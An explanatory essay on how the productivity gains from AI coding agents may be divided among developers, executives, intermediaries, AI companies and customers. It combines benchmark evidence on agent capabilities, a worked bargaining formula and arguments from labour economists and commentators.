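# Who gains when AI writes the code: workers, executives, middlemen and the politics of AI productivity gains

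## What the question is, and how a gain gets divided

A coding agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in plain language and writes, runs and corrects software over many steps. By late 2026 such agents write much of the world's new software. They create a productivity gain: more output, or more valuable output, from the same hours of work. Writers on technology and labour disagree about value capture, meaning who ends up with the money from such a gain. It could go to the workers who use the agents, to their employers' executives and shareholders, to the companies that supply the AI, or to customers through lower prices.

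### How far coding agents reach

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task they can complete, called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six tries at every task and fits a curve of success against human time. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

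Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, at about 50 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

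The twenty-seven hours, more than three working days, measures how hard a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success "half the time" is an average across tasks. GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and varied on the rest, so an employer who hands over such work still needs someone who can tell good results from bad. METR also warns that its human times come from people new to the project, closer to a freelancer than to an experienced employee, and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The growth trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworks METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human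 times. The doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

A stricter test measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects build tasks from their own code, at over 40 hours of work per task, and write down what a change must do before they would merge it. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero; the others earn points against a weighted list. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the October edition of this test, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. A month later Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. Typically, an agent fails because it fixes a bug in one place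 and leaves the same bug in another, or because it ignores the project's conventions. Cognition has little reason to play down what agents can do, since it sells one, but it concludes that models still struggle to infer what a user wants and to foresee the long-term effects of a change.

Results from outside coding benchmarks are similar. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). METR's researchers found none of the results useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", where those of a year earlier had been clearly below it. In *The Most Important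 Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts that extend METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, he found the forecast horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's.

Agents are very good at coding tasks that someone has specified well and can check. They are weaker, though improving, at working out what to build and judging whether it is right, so whoever does that work has some bargaining power.

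### Who lives off software

Employed developers write and maintain software for wages. Other staff, such as accountants and analysts, once had to ask a developer for a tool or buy one, but can now describe a small program to an AI agent and have it the same afternoon. Middle managers supervise both groups and report to someone above them. Executives decide strategy, budgets and appointments, and shareholders own what remains after the firm has paid its wages and bills.

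Other parties are outside the firm. Intermediaries such as software vendors, outsourcing firms, agencies and app stores earn their money by standing between those who make software and those who use it. AI companies rent out the agents. Customers pay for the finished product and gain when it gets cheaper or better. One person can hold several of these positions. A developer with company stock is also a shareholder, and an accountant who builds a tool to replace a subscription takes a little income from a vendor.

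How much the accountant can take is in dispute. Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that people confuse two practices. In "vibe coding" the user tells the agent what to do and never reviews the code. In "agentic engineering" a skilled person supervises the agent and is responsible for the result. They cite a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the users' saved changes. Vibe-coded changes in the dataset introduced security holes at nine times the rate of human-only work. The developers volunteered their sessions, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere. The distinction matters less for a private spreadsheet tool than for a payment system, and much of what non-developers want is closer to the spreadsheet tool.

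### Tasks, jobs and income

Predictions about these people often treat three questions as one: whose tasks AI can do, whose job disappears, and who gets the money. In *Will AI replace coders*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh and the product manager Lauren Wong (2026) object to inferring what will happen at work from what a model can do. They point to virtual reality, which technology leaders promoted for years as the next platform for office work but which firms adopted mainly for training and design. Besides being able to do the task, a tool has to solve a costly problem and fit the systems a firm already has.

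Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason specific to software. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for, and they argue that AI shortens only the second. Studies that predate today's agents found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If an agent cut that time to zero and changed nothing else, a developer would get through between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much work. They also cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which agents raised the number of lines written eightfold but releases by only 30%. Releases are a rough measure of output, since some contain more than others, but so wide a gap suggests that something other than writing code holds up the work.

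Their further claim, that better models will not change the other two parts, is less certain. Agents already test and debug code as well as writing it, and the recent progress in designing evaluations is progress in judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once a firm can delegate a decision to AI, its rivals can too, so the decisions worth paying for move up a level. They add that law and custom can keep a human accountable even where the technology no longer requires one. The first argument depends on people staying ahead of the models at each new level, which nobody has shown.

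Jobs can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with tasks. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Meanwhile, the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimate that it grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

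Income is also separate from employment, since a job can survive but pay less. American statistics have long distinguished programmers, who mostly carry out other people's specifications, from software engineers, who handle more of the whole process. Programming pays much less and has been shrinking for years. A job can also disappear from a firm's payroll because its holder left to earn more alone. Workers may also lose things that pay doesn't reflect. The coders whom Vredenburgh and Wong describe worried about becoming "babysitters" for AI, responsible for work they had not produced and did not fully understand.

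### A formula for dividing a gain

A small model of bargaining makes the question of money concrete. Let y be the value that a worker and an employer produce together in a year, after other costs. Let o be the worker's fallback, meaning what the worker would have if the two stopped working together, for instance from another job or from self-employment. Let r be the employer's fallback, meaning what the employer would have without this worker, after paying for any replacement. The surplus is what the two produce beyond the sum of their fallbacks, y − o − r. The worker receives the fallback plus a fraction b of the surplus, the bargaining share:

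wage = o + b(y − o − r)

The employer keeps the rest. Economists derive this rule from the mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory. Each side gains what it gets above its fallback, so the worker gains wage − o and the employer gains y − wage − r. The agreed wage maximizes the product of the two gains, with the worker's gain raised to the power b and the employer's to the power 1 − b. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula.

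Suppose b, the worker's share of the surplus, is 0.3. Before AI, the worker and employer together produce $100,000 a year. The worker could earn $60,000 elsewhere, and the employer would earn nothing without the worker. The surplus is therefore $40,000, and the wage is $72,000, which is the worker's $60,000 fallback plus 30% of the surplus. AI then raises joint output to $150,000. How the two divide the gain depends on their fallbacks, meaning what each could now earn without the other.

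| Case | y | o | r | Surplus | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 72 | 28 |
| AI raises joint output only | 150 | 60 | 0 | 90 | 87 | 63 |
| The employer can also fall back on AI | 150 | 60 | 80 | 10 | 63 | 87 |
| The worker can also earn 110 alone | 150 | 110 | 0 | 40 | 122 | 28 |
| Both fallbacks improve | 150 | 110 | 80 | −40 | They part | They part |

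If neither fallback changes, the worker gets 15 of the extra 50. Economists call that share, here 30%, the pass-through. If the employer can run the agent without the worker and still make 80, the wage falls to 63, which is lower than before AI, even though the pair produce 50% more. If the worker can use the agent to earn 110 alone, the wage rises to 122 and the employer is no better off than before AI. If both have these options, they make 190 in total apart and only 150 together, so no wage would keep them working together.

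With a bargaining share b of 0.3, an extra dollar of joint output adds 30 cents to the wage, an extra dollar on the worker's fallback adds 70 cents, and an extra dollar on the employer's fallback takes away 30 cents. If the worker's fallback doesn't change, the wage falls only when r rises by more than y does, which in this example means by more than 50. That holds for any bargaining share above zero. AI therefore cuts this worker's pay if it improves what the employer can do without the worker by more than it improves what they do together. The FrontierCode results matter here because an agent whose changes a maintainer would often reject is worth much more with a competent developer than without one, though that difference shrinks as agents get better at unsupervised work.

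This picture leaves out competition among employers, whose decisions largely determine a worker's fallback. If a rival firm with the same agents would pay the worker 100, then o is 100, and with r at zero the wage is 115. If every firm learns to manage without developers, the rival will offer less too. With o at 40 and r at 80, the wage is 49.

This example also leaves out prices. When all the firms in a market have the same agents, they may undercut each other until their larger output sells for no more than the old output did. Then y falls back to 100, the wage returns to 72, and customers get the whole gain. The AI company can also take a share before the worker and employer divide the rest. If it charges 20 for the agent, y falls from 150 to 130, which, with the original fallbacks, leaves a wage of 81 and 49 for the employer.

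Finally, the formula treats the employer as one person. In practice, the employer's part goes to shareholders, executives and managers, who bargain among themselves. A chief executive and a board that might appoint someone else each have a fallback, so the same arithmetic applies to executive pay. Ownership can also change who gains without changing any wage. A developer whose pay drops from 72 to 63 may still gain overall if they own enough of the firm.

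This formula can express the three main views of who gains. The first holds that AI raises o because workers can now build and sell software without executives, managers and software middlemen, whose income will move to those workers. The second holds that AI raises r because employers, shareholders and AI companies own the tools and can use them to replace people who ask for more, so the owners will keep the gains. The third holds that unions, law and ownership decide the outcome by setting b and by changing what each side can fall back on.

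## The case that executives and middlemen lose and workers gain

Two arguments support the view that AI will move income from executives and middlemen to workers. One is that AI can make the decisions companies now pay executives to make. The other is that software has become so cheap to make that people who know a line of work can build their own programs for it, without an employer, an investor or a vendor. Either could be right without the other. A company might replace its chief executive with software and pay its staff the same as before, or the staff might leave to build on their own while the chief executive stayed on.

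### Executives as decision-makers

In *Automate the C-Suite*, a February 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter, Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, makes a detailed case for replacing executives. The C-suite is a company's top executives, whose titles usually begin with "chief".

The argument starts in the 1940s, when mathematicians and economists developed a shared theory of what makes one decision better than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized expected utility, in which a rational person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm, which finds the option that scores best on a chosen objective while satisfying a set of linear constraints. The economist George Stigler used a similar idea to find the cheapest diet that met a person's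 nutritional needs. Dantzig's method required so much hand calculation that he went to see von Neumann, who was by then designing computers. In 1976 the economist Gary Becker extended the approach to most of social life, including the decision to have children. Weatherby calls the mathematics of optimization and the economics that developed with it "one phenomenon".

AI belongs to the same history because a machine-learning system is also an optimizer. Training adjusts it to score as well as possible on some objective over a body of data. Economists had described good decisions as maximization, which machines can now do. Weatherby concludes that these machines make executives and boards logically unnecessary.

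In the last step of his argument, Weatherby says offices lack the deep divide between manual workers and managers that opened in the factories Karl Marx described, where machines took over the work of applying tools to material. An analyst with a spreadsheet and a chief executive both choose among options using data, so when software can do the analyst's work, there is no obvious level at which automation has to stop, and it "smoothly slides up the org chart". He sees Project Vend, in which Anthropic had an AI model run a small vending business, as an early and clumsy attempt to automate the top of that chart.

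Weatherby says he is describing a tendency and not proposing a policy, and he does not expect companies to abolish chief executives. He thinks companies are adopting AI to tighten control over middle managers, and that they hope its effects will stop just below the C-suite. He argues that executives' work no longer justifies their wealth, if it ever did.

The philosopher Lisa Herzog (2026), in *A modest proposal for the use of AI*, reached a similar conclusion within hours of Weatherby, with a shorter argument. She exempts team leaders, who work alongside their colleagues. Higher up, she argues, executives decide about people and places from a great distance, using numbers other people have aggregated and options other people have written up. AI may lack emotional intelligence and real judgement, but those gaps matter less the further a job is from the actual work. A reader who had worked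 at General Electric commented with an example of a decision that the reader compared to picking the larger of two piles of beans, which the reader thought a rat could learn to do. Manufacturing wanted a design change that would cost the drafting department overtime. The general manager, worried about being late for golf, told the staff to work out the saving and the cost, and said he would then decide.

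In the General Electric story, the decision is a subtraction, but engineers, drafters and manufacturing staff had to find the two numbers. An AI general manager would have depended on them just as much and been just as far from the shop floor. If that distance is what makes executives' decisions bad, the obvious remedy is to let people close to the work make more of the decisions, which doesn't require AI. Another commenter proposed worker representation for that reason.

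Herzog replied that she had been only half serious, but that managers far from the shop floor do often make bad decisions about other people's work. She doubts that "running things" is a skill separate from knowledge of the thing being run. Anyone who believes it is, she added, has to wonder why that skill requires a human. Her argument therefore works best against companies that already hire executives as interchangeable decision-makers.

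Weatherby's argument needs evidence about how well AI performs an executive's job. The history of optimization cannot supply it, because two activities can share a mathematical description without one machine being able to do both. An optimizer also needs someone to choose its objective. Weatherby quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off", and he accepts that any plan with several goals is political. He also thinks that capitalism runs on a single goal, which would leave an executive little to weigh. But maximizing profit over one year can require opposite investments from maximizing it over ten, and someone has to choose between them. One of Herzog's commenters argued that whoever chooses the AI, adjusts it and decides which data it gets is then the real C-suite, with one more way to avoid blame.

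### What executives cost, and who would get the money

During the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan made a cost argument for replacing chief executives with AI in *A Case for AI*. He wrote that their job consists of measurable tasks that software can learn, such as allocating capital, setting market strategy and filling top posts, and that the average chief executive of a major company cost as much as almost 400 workers. *Let's Replace All Corporate Chiefs With AI*, published in The New Republic in spring 2026, gave a newer figure from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank: chief executives earned on average 281 times as much as the typical worker in 2024. The article proposed, partly as a joke, replacing at least half of the executives at America's 500 largest companies with bots and giving their salaries and stock options to employees.

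Shared across a large workforce, these sums would raise each worker's pay only slightly. If a company with 100,000 employees divided the pay of 281 typical workers equally among its employees, each would get a raise of about 0.3%. In a company of 5,000, the raise would be 5.6%. Herzog suggested that replacing executives would save far more than replacing the people who do the work. By a commenter's rough numbers for Apple, that is true per person replaced but not in total. Apple has about 120,000 employees and a dozen top managers. Even if every employee earned only the American minimum wage, about $15,000 a year, the payroll would be $1.8 billion, and the dozen managers would have to average $150 million each to cost as much.

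Executives' decisions matter more to a company than their pay. If a company makes $1 billion a year before paying its chief executive, replacing that person with free software whose decisions reduced this profit by 3% would lose the company $30 million, which is more than many chief executives earn. Replacing executives with AI to save money therefore makes sense only if the AI is nearly as good at the job.

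If AI did become that good, the bargaining formula implies that a chief executive's pay could fall even if the executive kept the job. Say the chief executive of this company could earn $5 million elsewhere and is paid that amount plus half of any surplus. After paying the best human replacement, the company would have $960 million. The surplus is then $35 million, and the chief executive earns $22.5 million. If the board could instead use software that would leave the company with $990 million, the surplus would shrink to $5 million and the chief executive's pay to $7.5 million. Software that left the company with only $950 million would not change the pay, because the board would still prefer the human replacement.

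In the successful case, the $15 million a year that the chief executive loses goes to shareholders. Wages stay the same because workers have no better alternatives to their jobs and no larger bargaining share. The same is true in the one scenario Weatherby describes in any detail, where shareholders force a company to replace its chief executive with a figurehead. Elsewhere he asks why the money should not go to a "democratized workforce", but nothing in the history of optimization leads to that outcome. Workers would have to own the company or have enough power to claim the money from its owners.

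Nolan compares chief executives to stock pickers. John Bogle, who founded the fund company Vanguard, saw that investors would earn more by buying the whole market cheaply than by paying experts to choose shares. The comparison is helpful because many investors acted on Bogle's idea and kept the fees they would otherwise have paid. They could move their money without a fund manager's permission, and Vanguard belongs to its funds, so savings go back to the investors. Employees can't switch chief executives that way, and most don't own the company.

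Nolan concedes that executives will escape automation, because they decide whose jobs to automate. Companies, in his view, exist to enrich shareholders and managers, and they count workers as a cost. He imagines employee-owned cooperatives managed by a computer, where the $15 million in the example would go to the workers as shareholders. He recommends that everyone else join a union. *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism* (Fong, 2026) quotes a later, gloomier warning from Nolan that AI is shrinking the part of the economy in which unions can help people at all. Fong answers that this is mostly a fear about white-collar work. He estimates that losing 30% of professional jobs would cut union membership from 10% of American employees to 8.9%.

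An anticapitalist blog, The Luddite, makes a stronger version of Nolan's objection. *A Response to Futurism's "CEOs Could Easily Be Replaced With AI"* (2024) responds to a claim by Anant Agarwal, the founder of the online-course company edX, that AI can replace 80% of a chief executive's work. The post replies that nobody would fly on 80% of an airplane. Its author, a software developer, could hand most of the job to a beginner, but clients pay for the ability to recognize the part a beginner would get wrong. The post also argues that even an AI that could do all of a chief executive's tasks would not settle whether it could replace one, because chief executives, like kings, are rich because of the power they hold and not because someone pays them well to do a good job.

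The comparison with kings suits founders who control their companies better than it suits hired executives, whom boards do dismiss. The New Republic puts the 2024 compensation of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, at $27 million and his fortune at $230 billion. If software did his whole job and Meta stopped paying him, he would lose about 0.01% of his fortune a year. A hired chief executive with little stock could see their pay fall much as the formula predicts if the board had a better alternative to them.

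The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, objects that Weatherby misunderstands the chief executive's job. Morozov says he will believe in an AI chief executive when one persuades the rulers of Saudi Arabia to write it a billion-dollar check. He argues that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by telling a story about the future, and that management is the least important thing they do. AI companies need unusual amounts of capital, though, so their leaders may spend more effort on fundraising than the head of a supermarket chain does. Weatherby had already described billionaire executives as salesmen for a system that no longer needs them, so the two agree that much of the job is selling but disagree about whether the selling is necessary.

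### Building without an employer

Executives could also lose income even if no board replaces them. One of Herzog's commenters expected people with business ideas to use AI agents from the first day for work that executives and middle managers would otherwise do, and to build companies worth millions or even billions with very few employees. Nolan's point that executives protect themselves doesn't apply to a company that never hires any. But such a company would also have few workers to share the money with, so most of it would go to the founder.

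Anil Dash, a technologist and writer who has spent a career building tools for programmers, wants coders who still care about the craft to build independently of the people who are laying off their colleagues. Coders could do this with the same AI tools that let managers do without them. In *What do coders do after AI?*, Dash (2026) puts the number of people the technology industry has laid off in the last few years at 700,000, and notes that some employers only use AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted. Dash argues that people who build things, not the "money guys", made everything the public loves about technology.

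In the formula's terms, Dash is asking coders to raise their fallback, which in the earlier example won the developer the whole gain from AI. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI can do an executive's job well, because a coder working alone needs much less management than a large company does. The coder does need to own the product and have customers who will pay for it. If thousands of other coders can build the same product with the same agents, its price will fall, and the fallback may not rise much.

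Dash divides coders into two groups, and most of those who need help are in the group less likely to follow the advice to build. This larger, quieter group took up coding as a stable, well-paid career. Dash expects employers to cut these jobs ruthlessly and to deskill much of the remaining work by having lower-paid product staff use AI to do the coding. The smaller group has coded since childhood, on nights and weekends as well as at work, and produces most startup founders. Part of what they lose is the craft, since they will describe and test software instead of writing it. The advice to build is mainly for them. Dash says coders will need other solutions to the job losses too.

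Independent coders who succeed may become employers themselves. According to Dash, coders have almost no history of organizing, and many side with management because they think of themselves as "future founders". When a coder builds a profitable product and hires people, income moves from an old company to a new one, whose staff may bargain no better than the old company's did.

People who aren't programmers can build software too. Gina Chua, an executive editor at Semafor, once led technology development for the 2,500-person newsroom at Reuters. Developers there were scarce, so most of the work was gathering requirements, writing business cases and ranking features. *The ease of vibe coding could upend the economics of scarcity* (2025) describes a different process at Semafor, whose newsroom has 40 people. Chua and another journalist, neither a technologist, were making tools between their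 other duties. One tool checks stories against the house style, another suggests headlines and a third finds related coverage in several languages. Chua made two in one day, one of them on a whim, with no list of requirements and no plan. A tool could be worth her time even if only two or three colleagues used it.

A tool is worth building when its total value to users covers the cost of making it. If a tool is worth $500 to each user, it needs 200 users to justify a cost of $100,000 but only two to justify a cost of $1,000. Cheap coding therefore creates software that no vendor would have bothered to sell, along with some that replaces a vendor's product. It also removes much of the need for a company's own middlemen, the staff who ration developers' time.

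The tools at Semafor show how little of this gain has to reach the builder. A program built for Semafor's house style is worth almost nothing to anyone else. It raises what the journalist and the company produce together but leaves what the journalist could earn elsewhere about the same, so the journalist gets at most a share of the gain, and only if pay is open to negotiation. Knowing the work lets a journalist build the right tool, but the journalist would be in a much stronger position to profit from it if they owned it and many newsrooms wanted it.

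Chua sees power in Silicon Valley moving from talented developers to "startup founders with a good idea", and does not predict that workers in general will win. A founder who once needed five developers, and had to pay what they asked, can now go further with one or none. That gives founders a better alternative to hiring and lowers developers' wages. A developer can gain from the same change by becoming a founder, or by being able to threaten to. Chua also warned of security flaws and badly designed systems, and pointed out that somebody still has to manage, market and charge for a product. Coding agents have improved a great deal since she wrote that in June 2025, but finding customers has not obviously become easier, and many employees have relied on their employer to do it.

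### Expert work for more people

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argues that workers could gain from AI without starting companies. He reasons that expertise earns a premium when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the controllers' median pay was $132,250 and the guards' was $33,380, because few people can do the first job and almost anyone can do the second. Computers made information easy to get, which raised the pay of people who use it to make decisions, such as doctors and lawyers, and removed many clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay range. Autor argues that AI could reverse this pattern because it can support judgement itself, so workers with some relevant training could take on tasks that only elite experts do now.

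Autor cites experiments with early AI tools. In one, writers with access to ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and the weakest of them did about as well as the median writer without it. In another, customer-service agents became 14% more productive, and novices reached in three months a level that had previously taken ten. Both experiments measured work rather than pay, so they don't show that the less skilled workers went on to earn more. Autor also expects AI to help mainly people who already have a foundation of knowledge. Someone with no electrical experience can watch a video about replacing a fuse box and still start a fire. An accountant who builds a reconciliation tool is in a better position, because they can usually tell when the accounts are wrong.

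In this argument, coders are among the elite. Autor lists software engineers alongside doctors, lawyers and professors as experts whose "monopoly power" AI could weaken. Nurses who take over some of a doctor's tasks gain, and accountants who take over some of a programmer's tasks might too. The programmer's services then become less scarce. Office staff as a whole can therefore gain even if the people who write software for a living do not.

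Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2025) is more exact about who loses. When technology takes over the easier parts of a job, fewer people qualify for what remains and their pay rises. When it takes over the expert parts, more people qualify and pay falls. Over roughly four decades of computerization, accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their number fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their number grew 175%. Multiplying wages by employment shows that total pay fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. Total pay in an occupation can therefore rise sharply while the people who were in it at the start earn less.

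The two economists found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialized the vocabulary was in a job's task descriptions, and a one-standard-deviation increase in expertise went with an 18% rise in wages. Vocabulary is only a rough measure of expertise, and the data reflect older software that followed explicit rules, so the numbers may not apply to AI.

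Autor and Thompson predict that senior engineers' pay should rise as AI takes over routine code and debugging, which they regard as the simple part of their job, and they spend more time on design. Entry-level pay should fall because those same tasks are the part of a junior engineer's job that requires expertise. Entry-level employment might still grow as people enter who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. The prediction about senior engineers holds only while AI is worse than they are at design.

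Autor calls his thesis a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast. He expects that if AI made human expertise worthless, most wealth would go to the owners of AI patents. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, argue that companies and AI developers may invest too little in tools that extend workers' abilities, because their incentives and a widespread belief in automation discourage such investment. The remedies they consider include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights for workers' expertise.

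Autor's main example of expert work spreading to more people is the nurse practitioner, and it depended heavily on institutions. Nurse practitioners diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors could once do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and they earned a median of $125,900. The profession had to create training programmes and a certificate, and win changes in the law despite opposition from the doctors' lobby. Most programming requires no licence, so newcomers can start at once. But the master's degree and certificate that nurse practitioners need also help to keep their pay high by limiting competition, and people who enter software with an AI agent and no credential lack that protection.

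## The case that owners and executives keep the gains

Most developers will still work for an employer, and a second group of writers expects employers to keep most of what AI adds to developers' output. They argue that AI makes well-paid staff easier to replace, that salaries don't rise with output, that firms can now record what their staff know, and that senior people choose the uses of AI that suit them. Much of this would raise r, the employer's fallback in the bargaining formula.

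### Replacing expensive developers

Anil Dash wants coders to build independently with AI, but in *Vibe Coding* (2025) he argues that technology investors concentrated on AI that writes code because they wanted coders to have less power and lower pay. A decade ago, he writes, software engineers held some of the best-paid and most powerful jobs in the history of labour, and they used that power to improve conditions for their colleagues and to press employers to behave more responsibly. Once they began to organize, he says, founders, board members and venture capitalists put billions into technology that would make engineers' work worth less. Dash concludes that this worked, citing the industry's layoffs and a five-year low in job listings for software engineers.

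The claim about what investors wanted and the claim about what happened to developers need separate evidence. Investors might have wanted cheaper developers and failed to get them, or developers might lose pay because of a technology that nobody built to cut their pay. Dash infers the investors' motive from timing and from who benefits, and he quotes no investor or internal plan. He also says later that coders have almost no history of organizing, which would make them a less obvious target.

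Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, offers an explanation that doesn't require a hostile motive. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy says the best predictor of what AI will learn to do well is whether a machine can check the result. A model improves by practising, so it needs a task it can restart, attempt many times efficiently and get an automatic score on. Code fits well because a computer can test whether a program works. No such test exists for a business strategy. In a review that Willison also quoted, Karpathy called training on checkable rewards the major new stage in building models in 2025, and gave mathematics and code as examples. Mathematicians had not been organizing against technology companies, so the rapid progress in mathematics favours his explanation over Dash's.

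Money may still have been a motive. In April 2026 Karpathy added that coding is worth more to business customers than most uses of AI, so the largest part of the development team works on it (quoted in Willison 2026). Some of that value presumably comes from the wages those customers hope to save. Investors could therefore have been betting on lower labour costs without caring whether developers organized.

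Well-paid workers can also lose out without anyone intending it. Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, for example because of bargaining or licensing rules, and economists call the difference a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) argues that jobs with high rents are especially attractive to automate, because a firm compares the cost of the machine with the wage it pays, not with what the worker could earn elsewhere.

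The developer in the earlier example earns $72,000 and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. If an agent could do the same work for $65,000 and the salary can't change, the firm saves $7,000 by switching. The economy loses $5,000, because it spends $65,000 to free a person whose time is worth $60,000 in another job. If the two sides can renegotiate, the developer stays, but at a lower wage. Because the employer could now make $35,000 without them, the wage given by the formula falls to $61,500. The developer loses the full $12,000 rent if replaced and $10,500 of it if the wage is renegotiated.

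Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States from 1980 to 2016 pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their other options. The loss of that premium explains about a fifth of the relative fall in pay among the groups most exposed to automation. Within those groups, the effect was largest for people between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay. Firms' cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of jobs that paid this premium offset 60% to 90% of that gain.

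These figures predate coding agents, and the workers most exposed to automation then mostly had no degree. The definition of a rent also excludes high pay for specialized skills, which probably accounts for much of a developer's salary. AI can still reduce that pay by making the skills less scarce, as Autor and Thompson found with earlier software.

How far pay could fall depends on the price of AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which competing firms replace workers and wages fall as more firms do so. In the extreme case, people who keep their jobs earn little more than the cost of the machines that could replace them. But owners may lose money too, because workers are also customers. Suppose one of ten firms saves $30,000 by replacing an employee, who then spends $50,000 less on the ten firms' products. That firm loses only a tenth of those sales, $5,000, so it gains $25,000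 overall, but the ten firms together lose $20,000. The loss shrinks if the employee finds other work or if the owners spend what they save.

A more optimistic view is that owners' share will grow but workers need not get poorer. The labour share is the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which estimates that further automation would lower it again but still raise average wages. For example, if output per worker is 100 and workers get 60% of it, average pay is 60. If automation raises output to 120 and cuts the workers' share to 55%, average pay rises to 66. Because the estimate is for the average, wages could still fall in some sectors, such as software development, where AI is changing the work fastest.

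Dash has found the tools useful. He no longer codes for a living and had fallen behind, which he compares to being an electrician who suddenly has to work in French. With AI he can again finish projects on nights and weekends. He sees no technical reason why companies couldn't use the same tools to let their staff do more instead of dismissing them. He attributes the harm to the owners' choices, which competition or law might change.

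### Ten times the output for the same salary

A developer who keeps the job may still get none of the gain, because a salary pays for time, not output. Steve Yegge, a programmer who has worked at Amazon and Google, described this problem in a February 2026 essay quoted in *The AI Vampire* (Willison, 2026). He asks readers to imagine that they are the only person at their company using AI, and that they work eight hours a day at ten times their old speed. In that case, Yegge argues, the employer "captures 100% of the value", while the worker is exhausted, resented by colleagues and not paid nine extra salaries.

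A salaried employee who can't get a raise may still be able to take the gain as time, because working fewer hours for the same salary raises pay per hour. The table shows this for a developer who earns $160,000 for 250 eight-hour days and becomes ten times as productive.

| Working day | Pay per hour | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours without AI | $80 | 1 times |
| 8 hours with AI | $80 | 10 times |
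| 4 hours with AI | $160 | 5 times |
| 48 minutes with AI | $800 | 1 times |

Yegge thinks about four hours a day of work with agents is realistic. If agents make a developer ten times as productive per hour, the employer would still get five times the old output for the same salary. But tenfold is a generous assumption. If output rises by 30%, as software releases did in the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a developer needs just over six hours to do what used to take eight.

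Yegge argues for a shorter workday as much because of fatigue as fairness. Agents do the easy work and leave people with decisions and difficult problems. In a conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, he compared this to Jeff Bezos's meetings at Amazon, where staff had solved every easy problem before Bezos arrived. Yegge now naps every day, sometimes twice. He also said the pressure to keep working no longer has to come from a boss. The agent finishes a job and offers to do more, and the developer says yes because the work is fun.

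A developer who uses AI agents can work a short day as long as nobody else knows how fast the work has become. Once colleagues have the same agents, the employer can see what eight hours produces. Suppose two developers each value a free afternoon at 20 points. Working longer than the other improves the chance of promotion, which adds 30 points, and working less brings a risk of dismissal, which subtracts 30. If both go home after four hours, each has 20. If one stays for eight, that person has 30 and the other has −10. If both stay, neither gains an advantage and both have 0. Each does better by staying, whatever the other does, so both work eight hours even though both would prefer the short day. To get the short day, they need an agreement that covers them both or an employer who sets shorter hours for everyone.

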